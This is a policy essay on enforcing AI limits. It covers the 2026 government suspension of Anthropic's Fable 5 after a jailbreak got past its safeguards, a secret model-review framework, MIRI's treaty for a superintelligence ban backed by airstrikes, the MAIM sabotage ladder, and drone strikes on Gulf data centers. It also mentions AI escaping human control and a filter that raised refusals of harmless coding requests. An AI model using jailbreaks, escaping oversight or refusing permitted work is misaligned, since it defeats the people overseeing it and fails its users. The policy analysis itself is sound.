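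BIS has only about 600 staff to raise those odds. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. Each year's budget has to cover controls on every sensitive American export, from machine tools to missile parts, and is less than Applied Materials paid in one settlement. In 2025 BIS still had only one export control officer in Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected smuggling took place.

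The government has also sent mixed signals about how serious the offence is. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* notes that prosecutors unsealed the Hao Global case, which involved H100 and H200 chips, on the same day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In November 2026 House Democrats asked for records on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), lawmakers want to know whether officials mishandled the investigation.

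### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Exported chips have to pass through customs, but people can use an AI model while it stays on its developer's servers. Until June 2026, no government had used export law to control who could use such a model. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the outcome as a de facto licensing system whose rules were still not public. It was unclear which models the system covered, who had seen its terms, and whether companies could still share models with allied governments.

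In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required several agencies to set up a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models were "covered frontier models". It also called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

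Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way of wording requests (a "jailbreak") that got past some of Fable's safeguards. Their report reached the government.

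David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration first asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or take the model down, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives Sacks's account alongside the company's. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

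The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt all new releases in the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so rivals and officials could repeat the test. If the finding is correct, taking Fable off the market did little to limit what attackers could do.

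On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It had also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and compute for government research.

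OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had permitted a full release. OpenAI had received no export order, and no law required it to ask for permission.

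### Whether the letter was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. BIS, the department's export control bureau, normally publishes its rules, but it can use such a letter to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The legal difficulty is whether letting foreigners use Fable counts as an export. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, would probably qualify. But someone who only sends Fable requests and reads its replies never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has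 treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and held in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. The department could answer that foreign companies copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own on the replies. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer that too.

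The grounds officials cited also fit poorly. One regulation concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter, Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

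A small legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic itself complied and argued its case in public, and it had clear reasons not to sue. It could have lost in court, and if the department's reading was right, every reply to a foreign user might have counted as a separate violation, for which the managers responsible could have faced prison. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts export decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company relied on federal contracts and had just filed to sell shares to the public, which an open fight with the government could have jeopardised.

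The government could also check compliance at almost no cost, since anyone with an account could see whether Fable was switched on. Iran and Iraq hid equipment from inspectors for years, but a company that sells a model to the public cannot hide that it is selling it. (A company that kept a dangerous model for its own use would be much harder to observe, and an order about foreign customers would hardly touch it.)

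### A licence with unpublished rules

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the end of July and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the text (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The index of withheld documents lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

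The National Security Agency has good reason to keep secret how it tests models for hacking ability, because publishing its methods would help developers train models to pass the tests and might help attackers. That does not explain why the public cannot know who decides, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal. American nuclear licensing involves secrets at least as dangerous, and Congress wrote its criteria and penalties into a public statute.

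The secrecy hurts some developers more than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. A small firm planning a powerful model therefore has to guess at rules its biggest competitors know.

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June controls made a voluntary programme voluntary in name only. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president with this power could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance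 or autonomous warfare, and the two were still in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Nobody has shown that the June letter was revenge, but a company in Anthropic's position could not rule it out. Published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

The complaint extends beyond the administration's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is generally friendly to the technology industry, also called the programme an involuntary approval system. Conner thinks the programme starkly contradicts the June order's promise of no mandatory licensing. Legally, the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate statute. Just Security had predicted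 that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme without statutory backing, but before any court ruled, the government got most of what a licence would have given it.

Anthropic, Rozenshtein and Conner all want Congress to pass a law that lets the government block a dangerous model through a defined and open process. They disagree with the administration much more about how it used this power than about whether anyone should have it.

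### Fines compared with gains

The AI laws now in force rely mostly on fines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its securities filing of 2 November 2026, and the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.006 percent of that. A developer might commit several violations at once, and bad publicity or lawsuits could make breaking the law more expensive, but the fine alone gives a large company little financial reason to obey.

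The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, but its cap of 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover applies only to prohibited practices such as social scoring. For developers of general-purpose models who break the rules for those models, the cap is 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines on these developers in August 2026.

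The Act's 3 percent cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so for a company growing as fast as the leading AI developers, the maximum fine is far less than 3 percent of current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times that a year later. At the earlier rate, a year's turnover would be $5.6 billion and the cap $168 million. At the later rate, they would be $68 billion and about $2 billion.

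| Measure | Largest penalty | Share of $17 billion in quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, at the 2025 rate | About $168 million | 1% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, at the 2026 rate | About $2 billion | 12% |

Losing the right to sell a model is a much greater threat. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic earns about $185 million a day. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had brought in only a twentieth of that, 18 days without them would have cost about $166 million, as much as the EU's cap at the 2025 rate. The real loss is unknown, because the company was smaller in June and many customers presumably used its other models. But a longer ban would have cost more every day, and rivals would have taken customers.

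The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer-economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explained why a drastic penalty can be useful even if a regulator hardly ever imposes it. They described enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent revocation. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

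Mild measures work in this scheme because the firm can see that harsher ones will follow if it doesn't comply. Persuasion without the threat of a penalty works only on firms that would have complied anyway. A regulator with only a drastic penalty does little better, because closing a large company over a paperwork offence is politically impossible, and the company knows it. Intermediate penalties make the threat of escalation believable. Punishing every lapse harshly makes well-meaning firms resentful, and they start to resist.

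The GPT-5.6 release is close to what the theory predicts. Two weeks after the government shut off a competitor's model, OpenAI held back its own in response to a simple request, although it disliked the process. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as its government contracts and its part in talks on the framework. But without the Anthropic case, it could reasonably have assumed that refusing would have no consequences. The government also moved down the pyramid in stages, first allowing a partial release of Mythos and then ending the controls once Anthropic had made its changes.

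The escalation was much less orderly. The government went from a private request to the removal of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, with no warning, fine or deadline in between. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A firm can't tell from this what would satisfy the regulator. Anthropic had also had government testers attack the safeguards for weeks before the launch, so a firm may conclude that careful behaviour offers little protection. In the terms used earlier for threats between states, the letter raised both the expected penalty for defying the government and the apparent chance of punishment for a company that had tried to comply.

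Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that, under their proposal, a regulator that bargains repeatedly with the same few firms can end up serving those firms or extorting favours from them. To prevent this, they suggested giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. In 2026 the American government refused to give such a group the text of its framework.

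For chips, the pyramid works on companies with something to lose. Nvidia and the big cloud providers depend on American licences, so changing the rules is enough to change what they sell, as the cancelled contracts of November suggest. A smuggler's shell company has no licence to suspend and no reputation to protect, so prosecutors have to start near the top of the pyramid, with arrests, and they can arrest only people within reach of a friendly court.

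Open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and run, are out of reach for another reason. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot shut off access to them. The letter that removed Fable in an evening would not have affected copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can therefore work only at certain chokepoints. A government can still try to stop publication, or limit the chips on which people train and run such models.

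## Proposals to enforce a ban on superintelligence by sanctions and force

The order that took Fable 5 off the market worked because Anthropic has to obey American law. It would not have bound a Chinese company or a foreign government's laboratory. People who believe superintelligence would kill everyone want a ban that covers them too, and some openly say it would need military force behind it.

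### Yudkowsky's call for a treaty

The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* in March 2023. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked governments to stop all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as methods improved. Governments would also track every AI chip sold, and their militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

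Yudkowsky rejects private violence. Under his proposed treaty, governments would announce in advance what they would attack and why, so any country could avoid an attack by obeying, much as people avoid prison by obeying the law. Someone who firebombs a laboratory offers no such choice and doesn't stop the other laboratories. Yudkowsky also thinks that people who propose a law should admit what force it relies on, which is partly why he mentioned airstrikes.

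### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website offers an illustrative treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and call many of their numbers guesses.

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Members would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could examine the code and data and pause a run that looked dangerous.

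Katalina Hernandez's complaint about bans defined by their outcome applies to one part of the text, the definition of superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But the drafters added a presumption that any unauthorised development over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an enforcer would have to prove only how much computing somebody had done. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such presumption, which is why governments have argued for over twenty years about what Iran intends.

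Under *Article XII*, any member of the treaty may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member may then sabotage the work by hacking, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. These rules also apply to countries that never joined the treaty or have left it.

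Several provisions offer the target some assurance. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, the assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory, extract resources or change a regime. It must stop once the agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat has abated. Saddam Hussein had no such promise, since even complete disarmament would not automatically have lifted the sanctions on Iraq.

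The promise would still depend on the attacker's self-restraint. In 2026 the United States gave several aims for its war on Iran, including stopping a bomb and bringing down the government. Article XII would forbid combining aims in this way, but a member that ignored the rule would face only a review by the agency's Executive Council, which could order extra monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against that member. Members also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, but a government is unlikely to agree that the bombing of its own data center was measured.

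No member would need permission before acting, because the council would review each action afterwards. The council would have 15 seats, five reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority with no veto. Vetoes have often kept the Security Council from acting, so this would remove that obstacle. It would also require the great powers to let a majority rule against them, which they have refused to do in the UN since 1945.

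### A coalition led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a fuller version that gives control to the two leading AI powers. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China, with no enforcement against others, would probably gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

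The proposed agreement keeps the limit of 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². The limit is strict even by 2025 standards. Developers used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so a new model could use at most a quarter of the computing used to train either. People could keep using existing models.

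Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers' tips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check whether chips at the monitored sites were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

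Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or easier to train on ordinary hardware. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would be offered asylum. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

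In this version, an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Probably neither country would join on other terms. To compensate, each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the inspectors learned. The United States might still have only satellite pictures of a Chinese building and no right to inspect it.

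Enforcement against outsiders starts with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by diplomacy and sanctions. The text on Protective Actions is nearly the same as the draft treaty's. Scher and colleagues considered leaving the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They decided to state it because deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules, and because the agreement can then set limits on the use of force.

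Scher and colleagues also tried to prevent countries from leaving the agreement the way North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, it could still be attacked. As they acknowledge, sanctions did not stop North Korea after it withdrew, so this clause would depend heavily on the threat of force.

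The agreement would make the two leading AI powers stop racing each other, possibly for decades. That makes it very deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, so by their argument it would need very strong enforcement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and propose proceeding in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

### Deterrence without a treaty

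*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will hold each other back even without a signed agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

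Proponents argue that a country that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Rival powers can't accept either outcome, so they will sabotage the project before it is finished. A government that expects this has little reason to begin. In Glenn Snyder's terms, this is mainly a threat of denial, because the saboteur threatens to make the project fail.

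They set out an escalation ladder, from actions a victim might never notice to open war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling data centers or nearby power plants |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or their power plants |
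| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect hacking to be enough in most cases and think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a saboteur could pass off much of the damage as bad luck. That helps to avoid a war, but it also makes the sabotage less useful as a warning, because a developer who blames a failed run on a software bug will fix the bug and try again.

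Their scheme assumes that rivals can find out what a project is doing, and they think a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. It also assumes that nobody can protect a data center. Missiles can reach any data center above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Governments must also be rational and understand the ladder in the same way, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

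To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build data centers far from cities, explain in advance what they would attack, and let rivals check that a site only runs consumer services. They also suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The scheme is meant to avoid lengthy treaty negotiations, but it would still need agreements to maintain it, and states can break agreements. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk.

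They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". This is a fair criticism of a bare promise to pause, but it applies less well to the agreement that MIRI's researchers published later the same year, which provides for both inspectors and airstrikes. The two camps agree that a ban must be backed by force, and differ mostly over whether states should also negotiate rules for using that force.

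In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the MAIM argument as a forecast and breaks it into three claims that lead to two conclusions. It is easy to overestimate the probability of a forecast that depends on several claims. If each of three claims had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only about one in three.

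MAIM's record so far is not encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues believe it already describes the position of the AI powers, but they also report that large corporations are financing several projects to build superintelligence. No government is publicly known to have attacked one of those projects to stop it. Covert sabotage may have happened, but the developers keep releasing stronger models. Either rival governments do not yet see these projects as bids for dominance, or the threat is too vague to deter the developers.

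Other critics doubt that being first would matter so much. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people easily overstate the military gains from AGI, because opponents adapt and great powers rarely win decisive victories over each other. Leaders who accepted this would have less reason to race in secret, and presumably less reason to attack a rival who was ahead. But the argument covers only an AI that its owner controls, so it does not address Yudkowsky's main fear, an AI that nobody controls.

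### What the Stokes report recommended

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. One of its nine recommendations is that officials run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, but none calls for bombing.

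Officials routinely use scenario exercises to think about a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Day After AGI, a series RAND already runs in which participants work through an invented emergency with a simulated national security adviser. Stokes's proposal is unusual in the question he wants the players to answer.

Stokes wrote about strikes as an option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and a passage suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He also called strikes the most dangerous option and the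 one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

Stokes wanted officials to study whether and when to intervene, but did not say that they should attack now or that an attack would be wise. Wilkins's headline, in which Stokes says it is time to consider strikes, is close to this position. Others went further. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), and the German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) describes a crazy proposal that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers.

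Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-run *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat any strike on its data centers as a declaration of war, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (蕃新聞, 2026). He argued that China should then hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also urged China to keep expanding its nuclear arsenal, and said he wanted to deter a war, not start one. Hu does not speak for the government, but his article shows that public discussion of strikes can add to demands for more weapons.

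William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it reckless to attack data centers over what they might be used for. Stokes's own report gives some reasons for caution, concluding that building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that AGI might arrive too gradually for anyone to observe. An earlier commentary from the same think tank, CNAS (2025), listed military pre-emption among proposed policies and recommended starting from humility, since nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

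Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS wants that channel used to discuss AGI. In early September, as Hu was writing, officials were preparing for the two countries' first formal dialogue on the risks of advanced AI.

### Finding a violation

Whether outsiders could detect a forbidden training run depends mostly on its size. An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second at best, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. About 780 could do it in a month. They would cost about $24 million and draw between 1 and 2 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. By CNAS's middle estimate, 780 chips is about 0.5 percent of the number that smugglers took into China in 2024.

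A run a thousand times larger would be much harder to hide. Finishing it in three months would take about 260,000 H100s and roughly 360 to 520 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Satellite images or electricity market data can reveal a site like that. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous system. The smallest violations, which are the hardest to find, are therefore probably also the least dangerous, at least until training methods improve.

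From outside, a data center training a forbidden model may look the same as one answering customers' questions. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that enrichment plants leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise that already exist at dozens of sites. Inspectors with access to the chips could usually tell whether a data center was training a forbidden model, but a country outside the treaty would not admit them, so enforcers would have to rely on spies and defectors there.

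Article XII also allows action against someone who "imminently intends" to break the ban, which would require judging intent, something the computing limits were meant to avoid. American agencies thought they had credible evidence about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002. The draft treaty and the Scher agreement allow 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. This would help an innocent member clear its name, but it would not have helped Iraq, whose accurate denials were not believed.

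### Targets that can retaliate

Supporters of a treaty reply that few governments would want to break it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that leaders who understood the danger would see building superintelligence as suicide. Even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. If a leader did not understand the danger, a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia could make clear that it would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to its members' lives, and the leader probably wouldn't risk it.

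The comparison with North Korea depends on a belief that many leaders do not hold. North Korea built its nuclear weapons despite the ban because it thought they made it safer. A government would be just as tempted by superintelligence if it expected a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of extinction, and the same reply concedes that some state might gamble on those odds. *The Path of Most Resistance*, another Perry World House paper, suggests why persuasion could be slow. Leaders feel less urgency about controlling a technology with intangible harms and ambiguous uses, particularly if control means giving up a national advantage.

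The coalition's threat is fairly credible against a small country with no powerful ally, but much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's frontier AI developers. In the early 1960s, the United States considered bombing China's nuclear plants but did not, even though China had not yet built a bomb. A superpower that joined would have to comply mainly by choice, with inspections to reassure the other superpower.

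LawAI, a research group on law and AI, complains that discussions of conquest by a country with AGI generally leave out nuclear deterrence. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House official argued that even a rival with a large lead in AGI can't fully impose its will on a country that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

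If that is right, it weakens MAIM in two ways. Nuclear weapons would protect a country's data centers from foreign bombers, and a country that was behind in the race would have less need to bomb because its own nuclear weapons would protect it. The argument fails if AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, a possibility that Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously. Nuclear deterrence would also offer no protection against an AI that has escaped human control, because there would be no government to deter.

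Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger of retaliation by relying on cyberattacks and keeping data centers away from cities. Yudkowsky accepts the danger because he thinks some people would survive a war but nobody would survive superintelligence. If he is right about that, his conclusion follows. The choice is much harder for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do. That person would need to know how likely a strike was to start a nuclear war and how much it would reduce the risk from AI, and nobody can estimate either well.

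Both MIRI texts cite past cases as evidence that such enforcement can work. The website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025, and the Scher agreement adds the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that governments will use force against a forbidden technology, but they are weaker evidence that force stops it. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges, and inspectors lost access to Iraq in 1998 and to Iran's enriched uranium in 2025.

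### Self-defence and states that did not sign

Both MIRI texts justify the strikes they propose as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. A training run is not an armed attack, and a strike on a project that might become dangerous years later would be preventive even under a generous definition of self-defense. Supporters can reply that the Charter's drafters did not foresee a threat that might leave no victims able to respond. That is an argument for changing the law, and governments would also have to consider that other states might use the new rule, as Iran or North Korea could by claiming that an American data center threatened their survival.

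Under the proposed Article XII, members would agree in advance not to treat Protective Actions against one another as aggression. How far that consent would hold is uncertain, because Article 103 of the UN Charter places a state's duties under the Charter above its duties under any other treaty. A bombed member could therefore repudiate its promise and appeal to the Charter's ban on force.

Non-members have an even better case, because a treaty cannot normally bind a state that has not agreed to it. The draft would deny them AI chips, forbid them to train large models, and allow attacks on them if they tried. India and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons without breaking it. The drafters accept that their ban is harsher than that treaty. They think a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and that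 no country can therefore have a right to build one. Scher and colleagues would also offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and they expect nearly all countries to join a coalition led by the United States and China.

The Security Council could supply the missing authority, as it did for nuclear smuggling with Resolution 1540. If the United States and China both wanted the ban, they would need only to avoid a veto from Britain, France or Russia and find enough other votes. Both MIRI texts list an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before force, but allow members to skip it in an emergency. A resolution passed at the start, before anyone was accused, would give the ban a much stronger legal basis.

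### Research that outgrows the data center

All these proposals assume that building superintelligence takes a large number of specialised chips, but that may change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, at that rate 10²⁴ would be enough after a little over six years, and 780 H100s could then train it in a month.

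Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could suddenly make every threshold in the treaty too high, and inspectors might learn of it late.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A group that size could be tracked through interviews and job records, and most researchers would rather keep a legal job than join a secret programme. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue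 a different approach unnoticed.

The agreement is also better suited to 2025 than to the end of 2026. Scher and colleagues judged it technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay could undermine it. It would leave existing models in use, and those models are now much stronger. If one could do a large share of AI research itself, governments would also have to control what people ran on their chips, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

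If training became cheaper, states enforcing MAIM would have more sites to find and less time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could one day check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. They describe this as speculative, and a government would have to trust an inspector that might have been tampered with. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't expect the standoff to last for decades, whereas MIRI's researchers want a halt that can last that long. If consumer computers became powerful enough to train a dangerous model, airstrikes could not enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

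## Data centers as targets: the Gulf attacks of 2026 and estimates of delay

Proposals to enforce a ban on superintelligence by airstrike assume that bombing data centers would delay AI long enough to be useful. Until 2026 there was almost no evidence either way. In the first days of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. According to the American news site The Intercept, this was the first deliberate military attack on privately owned data centers.

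### What happened to Amazon's sites

News reports date the attacks differently. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of the status log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, settles most of the question. At about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time on 1 March, "objects" struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. A second site there began to fail just before 10 a.m. the next day. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which contains the log for Bahrain, shows trouble there starting three minutes before the second site's. The attacks therefore took place on 1 and 2 March, Gulf time. The reports probably differ because it was still the evening of 1 March at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle when the last two sites failed, and the company did not blame drones until the following afternoon.

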